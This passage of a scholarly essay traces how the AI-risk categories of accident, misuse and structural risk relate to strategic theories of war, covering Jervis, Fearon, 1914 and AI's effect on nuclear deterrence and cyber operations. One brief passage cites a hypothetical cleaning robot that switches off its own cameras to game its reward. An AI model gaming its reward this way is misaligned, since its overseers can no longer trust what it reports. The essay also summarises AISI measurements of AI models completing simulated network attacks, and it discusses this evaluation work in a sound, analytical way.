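In Robert Jervis's view, fortifications and natural obstacles made attacking harder than defending for most of history. But the armies and mobile guns that supported the fortifications could also be used to invade, so a state could not prove that its army was only for defence. Even so, a moderate increase in one state's army did not put its neighbours in mortal danger, because defenders usually had the advantage.

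In the nuclear version of his doubly dangerous world, each side relies on vulnerable missiles aimed at the other's missiles. He thought missiles with several warheads might bring this about, since one such missile can destroy several others still in their silos. In his doubly stable world, both sides rely on missile submarines that nobody can find, and neither takes the idea of a limited nuclear war seriously. Those submarines can punish an attacker but do not threaten the other side's ability to retaliate, so each government can add to them without frightening the other.

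The political scientist James Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, placed Jervis's essay among the most influential on international relations of the previous 25 years. Jervis's scheme has two weaknesses as a purely structural account. He admitted that the definitions are not always clear and that many cases are difficult to judge. He also made much depend on what leaders believe. Before 1914 Europe's leaders expected the attacker to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Jervis wrote that Europe would have been in the doubly stable world if its leaders had understood the weapons they already owned. In the 1950s, by contrast, bombers and missiles were so vulnerable that the decade would have been more dangerous if governments had fully understood the danger Wohlstetter was trying to explain to them.

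The scheme also describes the problems of states that are content with what they have. Between the wars, Britain and France expected the defence to dominate and adopted a relaxed military posture. This would have worked well if Germany had also been content, but Hitler's Germany was not, and it put its effort into finding a way around the defence.

### Fearon's commitment problem

Two years before his paper on offence and defence, Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that anarchy and the security dilemma do not explain war as they stand. Because war destroys things that both sides value, the two governments would have done better to agree on the result beforehand, whatever it was, without fighting. An explanation therefore has to show what stopped them from agreeing.

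Anyone who finds the cause of war in the international system has to explain how war can happen between governments that calculate correctly and bear all the losses themselves. War is easy to explain if leaders are irrational, or if they enjoy the gains while soldiers and taxpayers bear the losses, but these explanations blame particular people or governments rather than the system.

Suppose two equally strong states dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each 10. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Any division that gives each state more than 40, and therefore less than 60, is better for both than war.

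Now suppose that attacking first raises a state's chance of winning to 55 per cent. Each state could expect 45 from a surprise attack, so only divisions that give each side more than 45 are safe. If attacking first gives a 70 per cent chance, each could expect 60, and no division of 100 can give both sides more than 60. Both would still much prefer an equal split, worth 50 each, to a war in which they attack at once and each expects 40, but neither can trust the other to keep to the split. In general, peaceful agreements stop being self-enforcing when the advantage of going first, here the difference between a 70 and a 30 per cent chance of winning, is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war.

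Fearon illustrated what he called a commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather both lived in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believably promise not to shoot. Meeting repeatedly does not help, because a man who has been killed cannot retaliate.

The result depends on the kind of advantage the offence has. If it raises the attacker's chance of victory, it can leave no reliable agreement possible. If it only means that attacking takes fewer lives and resources than defending, it narrows the range of agreements but cannot eliminate it, so long as attacking still takes some. If it makes complete victory and complete defeat both more likely, it may even favour peace, since governments that care most about survival have more to lose from fighting. Writers who claim that some new weapon favours the offence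 often don't say which of these they mean.

Fearon's gunslingers are also in a worse position than Schelling's householder and burglar. In the example with the numbers 40 and 10, neither government wants to attack a peaceful enemy, and each would attack only out of fear. Fearon thought it "farfetched" that two governments in that position would fail to talk their way out of it, and he cited an argument by the political scientist Robert Powell that rational adversaries would not be caught in Schelling's spiral. This is persuasive if the governments have days to talk and believe each other, but less so for the officer with a radar signal and a few minutes, who doesn't know whether the other side has already fired.

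The commitment problem also explains preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. In pre-emptive war, by contrast, a state attacks because it expects to be attacked very soon. Suppose a state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 30 per cent chance in every later year. Its rising rival could offer generous terms to avoid an attack now, but once the rival is stronger, nothing will stop it from demanding more. Even if the rival hands over everything in dispute this year, that may not make up for all the bad years that follow. The declining state may then fight even though both governments know each other's intentions and agree on who is stronger. Fearon stressed that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and not necessarily an attack.

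Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages had often been large enough to rule out every agreement, because Europe had been at peace for years with the same military technology it had in July 1914. He thought it more plausible that these advantages make other causes of war worse by leaving governments fewer acceptable deals and less room for bluffing or misunderstanding.

### The railways and the war of 1914

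Theorists of this kind cite the First World War more often than any other case. In June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. A month later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Russia supported Serbia, Germany was allied to Austria-Hungary, and France was allied to Russia. Within a week all of these countries and Britain were at war.

The English historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed the railways for the First World War. In *War by Timetable* (1969) he described how the general staffs of the continental powers had planned to move enormous armies to the frontiers by train within days or weeks, on schedules so intricate that nobody dared to improvise. Russian generals told the Tsar that if he mobilised only against Austria-Hungary, he would wreck any later mobilisation against Germany, so on 30 July 1914 he ordered both. Germany's only plan was to defeat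 France before Russia was ready. It required German troops to enter Belgium and seize the fortress city of Liège almost at once, so for Germany mobilisation meant war. On 1 August the Kaiser briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war and asked his chief of staff, Moltke, to send the whole army east, but Moltke replied that this was impossible.

Stephen Van Evera, an American political scientist, gave more weight to leaders' beliefs than to railways. In *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984), he argued that soldiers and politicians across Europe had convinced themselves that the attacker would win quickly. This belief made a lead of a few days seem decisive, so governments had reasons to mobilise early and in secret, and to be alarmed when others did. Jervis had already made a comparison with naval strategy that supports this argument.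 The governments that rushed their armies forward in August 1914 kept their fleets on the defensive, because everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns protected harbours.

Taylor's critics reply that the leaders knew what they were doing. Marc Trachtenberg, an American historian, found in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that statesmen in the last days of the crisis understood very well that general mobilisation would almost certainly lead to war. Germany had warned Russia of this on 29 July, and the Russians mobilised anyway because they had concluded that war was coming. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, delayed German mobilisation until Russia had mobilised because he wanted Russia to look like the aggressor. He would hardly have waited if he had thought everything depended on mobilising first. Fearon concluded from Trachtenberg's work that concern about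 striking first came late in the crisis and always had to compete with the political disadvantages of appearing to start the war.

The timetables that Moltke said made it impossible to turn east were partly the result of a choice he and a few colleagues had made in 1913. The German general staff had kept an alternative plan for deploying in the east, but stopped updating it that year. After the war, a German railway general published a detailed scheme to show that the army could have turned east after all.

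The German historian Fritz Fischer went much further. In *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (published in German in 1961 and in English in 1967), he argued that Germany's leaders had been willing to risk a great war, and had encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia, because they wanted their country to become a world power. He drew on the programme of annexations and economic domination that Bethmann Hollweg's office prepared in September 1914. In a later book, he also cited a December 1912 meeting at which Moltke told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came, the better. Critics answered that the September programme was written after the war began, so it may record ambitions that the war itself encouraged, and that the 1912 meeting led to no clear plan for war.

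Jack Levy and William Thompson, whom Scheideler quotes, give a structural version of Moltke's reasoning. They hold that German leaders feared that by 1917 they could no longer be confident of beating Russia and France, and acted before their position got worse. In this account, Germany is a declining state in Fearon's sense. Jervis thought it partly misleading to ask whether Germany fought to expand or to protect itself, because its leaders believed an early war was the best way to do both.

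Zwetsloot and Dafoe's rough test is to vary one actor's behaviour and see whether the outcome changes. If Taylor was right, another chancellor or tsar would have faced the same railway schedules and probably the same war, whereas if Fischer was right, a different government in Berlin would have made a large difference. The evidence seems to fit neither completely. The railways shortened the time for diplomacy in the last two or three days, and German fears about Russia arose from a real shift in power. But the decisions that made a general war likely came earlier, and the people who took them knew the risk. The railway example is weaker than its fame suggests, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still dispute how important the railways were.

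### How often states strike first out of fear

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the American political scientist Dan Reiter tested whether fear of surprise attack is a common cause of war. He examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found only three in which the attacker struck mainly because it believed it was about to be attacked: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

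Three wars out of 67 is less than 5 per cent, and even these three are open to argument. Anyone who accepts Trachtenberg's account of July 1914 might exclude the First World War, leaving two. The count is good evidence against the view that international politics is a powder keg that any spark can set off.

Reiter explained the rarity partly by the political consequences of attacking first. A government that does so gives up any remaining chance of peace and may lose the sympathy of its allies and its own public. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, and the chief of staff asked for permission to bomb first. The prime minister, Golda Meir, refused because she expected to need American help and did not want Israel to seem responsible for the war. In the model above, these political consequences make a mistaken first strike more damaging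 and so push the threshold back up.

The count is consistent with the model, which predicts pre-emption only when a first strike is attractive enough and suspicion is high enough. These conditions seem to coincide rarely. The low count may also reflect the success of survivable nuclear forces. A list of wars leaves out crises in which a government came close to striking but held back, and it is weak evidence about nuclear war, which has never begun this way. If one of the three cases was the First World War, pre-emptive wars can do great harm even though they are rare.

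Reiter's result means that anyone who argues from first-strike pressure has to explain why the usual restraints would fail in that case. It has less bearing on preventive war, which Fearon thought more common and important than preemptive war. Taylor had thought so too, and fifteen years before he blamed the timetables, he wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 had started as a preventive war.

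## How much of the AI division came from strategic studies

The documents of 2016 to 2019 suggest that the division of AI risk came only partly from strategic studies. Scholars of war supplied much of the structural category, but machine-learning researchers, grant-makers and people worried about dual-use science were already using "accident" and "misuse". Strategists had separated planned, accidental and inadvertent wars decades before anyone sorted AI risks, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe had both studied international politics, but the documents don't show that the three AI categories are those kinds of war renamed.

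### The case for descent from the study of war

The best evidence is the 2019 article itself. Its examples of railways, vulnerable nuclear forces and the "cybersecurity dilemma" all involve governments that do not want a war but act out of fear. The term "cybersecurity dilemma" comes from the political scientist Ben Buchanan, who observed that a state may break into a rival's networks only to learn whether an attack is coming, yet look as if it is preparing one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's list of questions to ask about a new technology begins with whether it makes defensive and offensive actions hard to tell apart, one of Jervis's two variables.

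Dafoe was already working with these ideas in 2017. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, his slides for a machine-learning workshop that year, he proposed studying the "strategic properties" of technologies, including the balance of offence and defence and the advantage of moving first. He also named nuclear stability as one of six extreme challenges from near-term AI. Automated systems might escalate a conflict or retaliate with nuclear weapons on their own, and AI-assisted intelligence, cyber operations and drones might expose nuclear forces to attack.

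In *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the Oxford centre he directed, Dafoe (2018) named four sources of catastrophe: lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman systems not fully aligned with human values, and competition that forces everyone to give up what they value. He headed the entry on war "Preventive, inadvertent, or unmanageable great-power (nuclear) war". "Preventive" and "inadvertent" are technical terms from the literature on war. He thanked Zwetsloot for his help, along with scholars of international relations and Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary.

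These documents show that Dafoe brought the theory of war to AI, but not that he took the three-part division from it. The four headings in the 2018 document do not match the division into accident, misuse and structure, and the 2017 slides list nuclear stability and "Accident/Emergent/Other Risks" as separate entries. Neither document compares planned, accidental and inadvertent war with three kinds of AI risk.

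### Where "accident" came from

AI writers used the word "accident" before Dafoe did. Lee Sharkey, a writer on AI safety, traced its history in a 2017 online essay. The earliest use he found was in a 1984 afterword to a science-fiction novel by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky warned that people who let a servant choose the means expose themselves to "accidents and incidents", and he cited the Sorcerer's Apprentice. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price quoted Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who in pessimistic moments thought an AI accident was more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease. Neither remark has an obvious connection to nuclear strategy.

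The definition of accidents came from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and other researchers at Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. The paper defined them as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from bad design, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own cameras. It might throw away something valuable because having it ask about every object is impractical. It might experiment by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

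"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong goal, may know the right goal but be unable to check it often enough, or may have trained the system badly. The paper notes that similar problems arise in almost any engineering discipline. It also tries to avoid arguments about superintelligent machines, on the grounds that they could become too speculative, and the modest word "accident" suited that aim.

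"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in June 2016. Karnofsky had used "accident risks" the month before, and he added a link to the paper after it came out. The paper's acknowledgments list him among those who gave feedback, so the two groups were in contact, and the publication dates cannot show who first chose the word "accident".

In *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, Sharkey urged others to adopt the term "AI accidents" deliberately. He thought that "AI risk" made listeners think of science fiction. "AI accidents" would make clear that harm doesn't require malice, and would put the concerns of sceptics and worriers on one scale, from a self-driving car crash to a catastrophe. He pointed out that engineers talk of car accidents and bridge collapses rather than "car risk". He saw it as an advantage that such words exclude other subjects,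 such as the air pollution caused by everybody driving.

Pollution from ordinary driving is almost exactly the example that later writers used to explain structural risk, so the choice of "accident" helped produce the narrowness that Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained about. But Sharkey himself divided the risks from AI into accidents, deliberate misuse, and risks to society from intended use, which "may result from coordination failures". His example of the last was mass unemployment. His division is very close to the 2019 one, and it came more than a year earlier and made no reference to war. Nothing published shows whether Zwetsloot or Dafoe had read Sharkey.

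The "accident" category may also have come from strategic studies. Perrow and Sagan had explained accidents in complicated organisations, and in 2016 Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at a Washington defence think tank, applied their theory to autonomous weapons. But Perrow and Sagan studied how the parts of an organisation interact, while Amodei and colleagues looked for faults in an AI system's goals, supervision and training.

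Security analysts later borrowed from machine-learning safety researchers. CSET's *AI Accidents*, a 2021 report for policymakers, sorts failures into the researchers' categories of robustness, specification and assurance. It adds that competitive pressure makes such failures more likely.

### Where "misuse" came from

Karnofsky was writing about misuse in 2016, and Amodei and colleagues listed "abuse" among the related problems they left to others. They counted a criminal training his own system to break into websites as abuse, and a criminal fooling someone else's face-recognition system as a security problem. The work they cited under "abuse" was the 2015 open letter in which AI researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons, so the category had a military element from the start. In 2017 DeepMind's new ethics unit also paired "misuse and unintended consequences".

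*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was the fullest treatment of misuse before 2019. Its twenty-six authors included Dafoe, Amodei and Scharre, as well as people from a computer-security company and a digital-rights group. Four of the seven people whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe later thanked for comments had also worked on it. The report considered only cases in which someone sets out to undermine another's security. It expressly left out mass unemployment, races to the bottom on safety, and conflicts that spiral out of control between parties without malicious intent, though it called these threats real and urgent. Dafoe's later article took up much of what it had left out.

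Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that people concerned with misuse looked for lessons in "other dual-use fields such as biotechnology". Biologists had faced this problem in 2011, when two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread among ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that might help someone make a weapon, then reversed its advice a few months later. Review before publication, one of the measures AI researchers were discussing in 2019, follows the same reasoning as the board's original request.

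The misuse category does overlap somewhat with strategic studies. Nuclear non-proliferation is also an attempt to keep a dual-use technology out of dangerous hands, and strategists have written about it for as long as they have written about deterrence. But the misuse category includes no theory of why wars begin. It usually concerns criminals, terrorists or repressive rulers, and the usual remedy is to deny them the technology.

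### Dafoe's list of structural sources

Dafoe presented the structural idea shortly before the article came out. Dafoe, in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, his slides for a Future of Life Institute conference in January 2019, put "Accidents" and "Misuse" on a slide headed "Structural Risks from Artificial Intelligence", credited to Zwetsloot and himself. The next slide adds eight "Structural Sources of Risk":

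- diffuse harms and benefits
- high uncertainty
- a fast-moving, dynamic problem
- irreversible achievements
- unclear responsibility
- dual use and broad availability
- highly technical subject matter
- competitive incentives

Earlier in the same talk, Dafoe had used these eight items, in the same words, as the "Governance Properties of AI", his reasons why AI would be hard to govern. War and the offence-defence balance are not on the list. Competitive incentives could come from Waltz or Fearon, or just as well from a business textbook. Diffuse harms and unclear responsibility are familiar from environmental policy. Dual use was the main concern of the people who worried about misuse.

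Other slides in the talk list strategic stability, power shifts and militarisation, and include a note that competition between great powers makes many of the problems worse. Slides also leave out what the speaker means to say aloud. So it is too strong to conclude that "structural" at first meant little more than "hard to govern", and that the theory of war arrived with the examples in the February article. But when Dafoe stated the sources of structural risk in eight lines, he did not use the strategists' terms.

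The same talk mentions *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a paper that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Dafoe's institute, had circulated in draft. Bostrom described ways a new technology might devastate civilisation. It might carry a hidden danger that its inventors set off by mistake, or give any malicious person enormous destructive power. It might also create bad incentives, either by tempting powerful states with a safe first strike or by rewarding millions of people for each doing a little damage. Apart from the stakes, these closely resemble accident, misuse and structure. Bostrom's first-strike case came from nuclear strategy, and his case of many small harms was a worse version of global warming.

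### Other roots of the structural idea

Dafoe's training also suggests a source outside strategic studies. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that his academic work began with technological determinism, the question of how far technology shapes society regardless of what people want, and later turned to great-power politics and peace. He had concluded as an undergraduate that history is not simply the sum of everyone's efforts. Sometimes, when people push in one direction, the system pushes back with equal force, which he compared to general equilibrium effects in economics. He cited Germany and Japan, whose economies returned to their earlier growth paths within a decade of being devastated in the Second World War.

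This is very close to the 2019 article's test of changing one agent's behaviour. Dafoe gave the interview six years after the article, and people tidy their intellectual histories in hindsight. But in a 2015 paper on determinism, published before he worked on AI, he named military and economic competition as the mechanism, so his history of technology was already partly about war.

People in AI safety had also been discussing competition for years. Karnofsky warned in 2016 that institutions "racing" to deploy powerful systems might not take enough precautions, though he classed this as an accident risk. Dafoe's 2017 slides quote Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, on a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety. Dewey gave a talk, *Potential risks from advanced AI*, to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. He used "strategic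 risks" for harm caused by how powerful actors react to the prospect of advanced AI, and thought the movement had paid these risks too little attention. Dafoe's 2018 agenda credits Dewey with a clear statement of the risk from competition. It describes all four of its catastrophes as negative externalities, the economist's term for harm that falls on people other than those responsible.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also took examples of harm that nobody wants from outside the study of war, including climate change and segregation. Climate change is a standard problem in economics. The best-known model of segregation is by Schelling, who also wrote about nuclear strategy. He put two kinds of coin on a board to stand for two groups of households, and let each coin move if too few of its neighbours were like itself. The board usually ended up sharply divided, even when every household was content to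 be in a local minority that was not too small.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe named no author for the example, so they may not have had Schelling in mind. His career still shows why it is hard to say how much of the division came from strategic studies. He studied both neighbourhoods and surprise attack by working out what happens when each person's best choice depends on what others do. Much of what the structural category shares with strategic studies is this method, which economists also used.

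### Matching kinds of war to kinds of AI risk

If the AI categories had come from the strategists' list, the two lists should correspond, at least roughly.

| How the war begins | Nearest AI category | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| A government plans an attack | Misuse | Strategists hoped to deter the attacker; misuse policy mostly tries to keep tools from him |
| A weapon malfunctions | Accident | An AI system can cause an accident by doing exactly what its designers specified |
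| An officer acts without orders | Misuse | Strategists counted this as accidental war |
| A radar gives a false alarm | Accident | The danger also depends on the pressure to fire quickly, which is structural |
| A crisis escalates although neither side wanted war | Structural risk | One leader may be able to stop it |
| A declining state attacks before it grows weaker | Structural risk | The attack is deliberate |
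| A third country tricks two great powers into fighting | Misuse | The trick works only if the great powers are ready to react |

The row on crises is the most likely to mislead. Inadvertent war belongs with structural risk because neither requires a malfunction or a wrongdoer. A reader might file it under accidents, as Kahn did in 1962, because "inadvertent" means unintended and Amodei and colleagues defined accidents by "unintended" behaviour. But in an AI accident the system does something its designers did not intend, whereas in an inadvertent war people and machines do what they are meant to do and only the result is unintended.

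Even this match is imperfect, because one government's restraint may matter a great deal in a two-sided crisis, unlike one employer's in a market of thousands. George's advice was for individual leaders, and the danger Posen described would shrink if one side changed its war plans. A two-sided crisis can therefore have structural causes and still fail the 2019 test. The test fits labour markets better than it fits the cases Zwetsloot and Dafoe knew best from their training.

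No kind of war on the strategists' list corresponds to AI risks such as the loss of jobs or privacy, and none corresponds closely to the risk of a machine pursuing a badly chosen goal with great skill. The strategists also wanted to know how one event, a nuclear war, might begin, whereas the AI division covers harms as different as a car crash and a monopoly.

Later research has also drawn lessons for AI from nuclear history. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works and sorted them into four areas: the early control of a new technology, international strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Critics object that AI is unlike a nuclear weapon because it is mostly software, has many civilian uses and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replied that the comparison can still be useful because nuclear studies offer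 well-developed concepts of deterrence and stability, warnings about what failed, and precedents for radical proposals.

Hatz's findings suggest that writers on AI more likely borrowed concepts about strategy than the whole division. The works that use ideas such as deterrence mostly concern rivalry between states. Those about AI safety within a country draw on the regulation of nuclear power stations, aviation, medicines and finance. Nearly all of these date from 2024 or 2025, years after "accident risk" was in common use. However, Hatz included only works that explicitly draw on the nuclear case and make recommendations, so she would have missed writers who used ideas from strategic studies without saying so.

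### Records that would settle the question

Unpublished papers could show more than the published ones, and the most useful would be drafts of the February 2019 article with comments from the people Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked. A draft that compared kinds of AI risk with accidental and inadvertent war would be strong evidence that the theory of war shaped the whole division, while one that began with the eight governance properties and added the railways later would be evidence against it. Zwetsloot's notes would matter as much as Dafoe's, since most of the surviving slides and agendas are Dafoe's and may understate Zwetsloot's contribution.

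The best source on how "accident" and "misuse" were chosen is the correspondence between Open Philanthropy's staff and the machine-learning researchers in 2015 and early 2016, when both groups were settling on their terms. Interviews would also help, but the people involved would be recalling words they chose about ten years ago, and the three-part division has since become so familiar that they may struggle to remember how it looked before.

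## The claim that AI can make war likelier without accident or misuse

The first half of the structural argument, that AI can push even sensible governments towards war, is testable. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, where the argument has several steps and could fail at any of them.

### From better sensors to a first strike

Nuclear powers keep some missiles in underground silos, whose positions their enemies know, and others on submarines or on lorries that move about the countryside. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, explains that destroying a silo takes an almost direct hit, while a lorry is easy to destroy if the attacker knows where it is at that moment. Submarines and lorries give a country its second-strike capability as long as they stay hidden.

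AI might make missiles and submarines harder to hide. Satellites, underwater microphones and intercepted messages produce far more data than analysts can examine. Software could search all of it for the outline of a missile lorry or the faint noise of a submarine's machinery, and combine clues that mean little separately. Such changes in sensors and weapons don't require a machine cleverer than people, and Dafoe called them "relatively mundane" in a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute.

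Suppose country A learns to track most of country B's hidden missiles. A may want this only to limit the damage if B ever attacks, but B cannot know that. In calm times B can build more missiles or hide them better. In a crisis it has no time for either, and its leaders may fear that their missiles won't survive the first hour of a war. They may move their missile lorries out of base, let local commanders decide when to fire, or consider firing first. A's analysts see the lorries leaving and know that they will soon be harder to find. By Schelling's reasoning, good tracking has made a mistaken first strike less harmful to A, so A would attack on a weaker suspicion, and B can work this out too.

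If war followed, both sides might fight it with weapons from the 1980s. AI would have contributed only by changing what each government feared and what it stood to gain by moving first.

The argument holds even if A's technology is less capable than B believes. B's spies may overrate a new system, or A's officials may exaggerate its abilities to get more funding. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a paper on competition between the United States and China, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack.

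The step from fear to attack is much less certain. If A has submarines that B cannot find, a first strike would probably lead to B's own destruction, while waiting leaves some chance of peace. Firing first helps B only if it would destroy enough of A's forces to matter, or if a limited nuclear strike might frighten A into stopping. B could instead build more missiles, or prepare to launch as soon as its radars show an attack. Preparing to launch on warning is also dangerous because a false alarm could start a war, but such a war would look like an accident to which AI had contributed only indirectly. Governments have also seldom struck first out of fear. Reiter counted three cases, though none was a war between two nuclear powers.

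### Whether anyone could find all the missiles

Nikita Lalwani, who has studied this question with Sam Winter-Levy, told 80,000 Hours that a state could undermine a rival's second-strike capability in three ways. It could destroy the arsenal in a "splendid first strike", cut the rival's leaders off from their weapons, or shoot down any missiles that survived. Destroying the arsenal would require finding every submarine and mobile launcher at the same time. According to the interview's summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, there is no margin for error.

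Finding every launcher is hard even when A is very likely to find each one. Suppose, for illustration, that B has 100 mobile launchers and A has a 95 per cent chance of knowing the exact position of each. If the errors are independent, the chance that A knows all 100 positions is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent, and A misses five launchers on average. At 99 per cent for each launcher, the chance of finding them all rises to about 37 per cent. Few governments would risk their cities at either of those odds. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a decoy that fools A's software once may fool it everywhere, and a spy who reads B's patrol orders finds every launcher at once.

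Missile defence makes a first strike easier. AI Frontiers notes that an attacker with working defences may not have to destroy everything, because interceptors might stop the few missiles that remain. Tracking and interception could therefore together make a first strike look possible, even if neither would be enough alone.

Mobile missiles on land seem more exposed than submarines. The online essay *AI and ISR* reports researchers' estimate that a moderately sized group of radar satellites could plausibly keep almost continuous watch over most areas where such missiles might operate. Radar works at night and through cloud, so moving the missiles in the dark would no longer help much. B could still use tunnels and decoys, or attack the satellites, but A might read an attack on its satellites as the start of a nuclear attack.

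The sceptics have a stronger case at sea. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI could improve submarine detection, by helping to process the sounds picked up by passive sonar, which listens without giving away the searcher. Sanchez expected the improvement to be gradual and thought a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

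Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reached a similar conclusion and explained what limits detection software. The sea is noisy, and the noise keeps changing. A program that reports fainter sounds will catch more submarines but also raise more false alarms, and it cannot recover a signal that background noise has drowned out. Submarines have become so quiet that the range of passive detection seems to be shrinking despite better sonar and processing, and nuclear submarines occasionally collide because neither crew has heard the other. American missile submarines patrol alone in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, so an enemy would struggle even to begin a search.

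Chinese and Russian submarines are easier to detect, and both countries keep them near home, where aircraft, ships and attack submarines can protect them. Stefanick argued that new technology would help these defenders first. A navy can install and maintain sensors off its own coast much more easily than off an enemy's. He expected missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years.

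The 1980s offer a rough test of what governments do when their forces are vulnerable. According to Stefanick, American attack submarines were then vastly superior to Soviet missile submarines. In 1985 the United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific, about twice as many as in 2022, and its navy openly planned to hunt Soviet missile submarines in their home waters. The Soviet Union responded by committing much of its navy to guarding them. This suggests that a government with vulnerable forces may protect them instead of using them early. But Posen worried about how Soviet leaders would behave if the Americans started sinking those submarines in a conventional war, and that was never tested.

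Other researchers are less confident about the sea. In *Transparent Oceans?*, a study from the Australian National University, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues judged that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s. The disagreement is partly about time, since Stefanick's firmest predictions cover the next two decades. Sanchez also assessed particular technologies, while the Australian researchers had to allow for future discoveries. The newer studies are a better guide to the next twenty years, but neither can rule out a later breakthrough.

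Secret programmes may be further ahead than the public ones. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) described China's "Transparent Oceans" initiative and its uncrewed underwater vehicles, and warned that public information was too limited for firm conclusions. He was mainly concerned about American attack submarines, which help to deter an invasion of Taiwan. Sensors that can find attack submarines might also find submarines carrying nuclear missiles, so a programme designed for conventional war could worry nuclear planners.

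The same technologies may also protect nuclear forces. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) expected them to help states track submarines, bombers and mobile launchers, but also to give states new ways to deceive an enemy, stay in contact with their own forces and detect an attack. AI could strengthen or weaken deterrence overall, and its effect may differ between land and sea.

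### Cyber operations

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought AI could produce similar pressures in computer networks by worsening the cybersecurity dilemma, in which spying looks like preparation for an attack. Breaking into a well-protected military network may take months, so both spies and saboteurs have to get in long before a war. If the network carries nuclear warnings or launch orders, a defender who finds an intruder may have to assume the intruder is preparing an attack. Each government therefore has a reason to enter its rival's systems early and to react strongly when it finds the rival in its own. AI would add to this pressure if, as many analysts expected in 2019, it helped attackers more than defenders.

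The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, has published some of the best measurements of AI's offensive skills. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AISI staff timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. They then calculated the task length, in expert working time, at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, this was 16 minutes.

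In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so the tests could no longer measure its limit.

AISI also tested whether models could carry out complete attacks on small simulated company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also finished another attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

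These results show fast progress in attack skills, but they are weak evidence about the balance between attack and defence. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the models started with access to them, though getting in unnoticed is often the hard part. AISI acknowledged that its evidence does not show how the models would perform against real, defended systems, and it was adding active defences to its tests. Its staff also worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which covers how defenders can use the same models to strengthen systems and detect threats. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (May 2026) made the same point about tools that find software flaws, which help whoever uses them.

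Better tools on both sides might eventually favour the defender. Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe made an argument of this kind in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). In a simple version, a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a chance *p* of finding any one of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that he finds and the defender misses, which on average number 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). If both sides find 10 per cent of the flaws, the attacker has nine he can use. If both find half, he has 25, and if both find 90 per cent, he has nine again. Better tools therefore help the attacker at first and later help the defender. But the defender must also repair the flaws he finds, and the operator of an old power station may leave known flaws in place for years.

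Even a clear advantage for attackers would have an uncertain effect on the cybersecurity dilemma. If AI can break into a network in hours, governments have less need to gain access years in advance, so there would be fewer intrusions to misread. But governments would also have more reason to fear a sudden attack once a crisis began. AISI's measurements can't show which effect would be larger.

### Shifts in power

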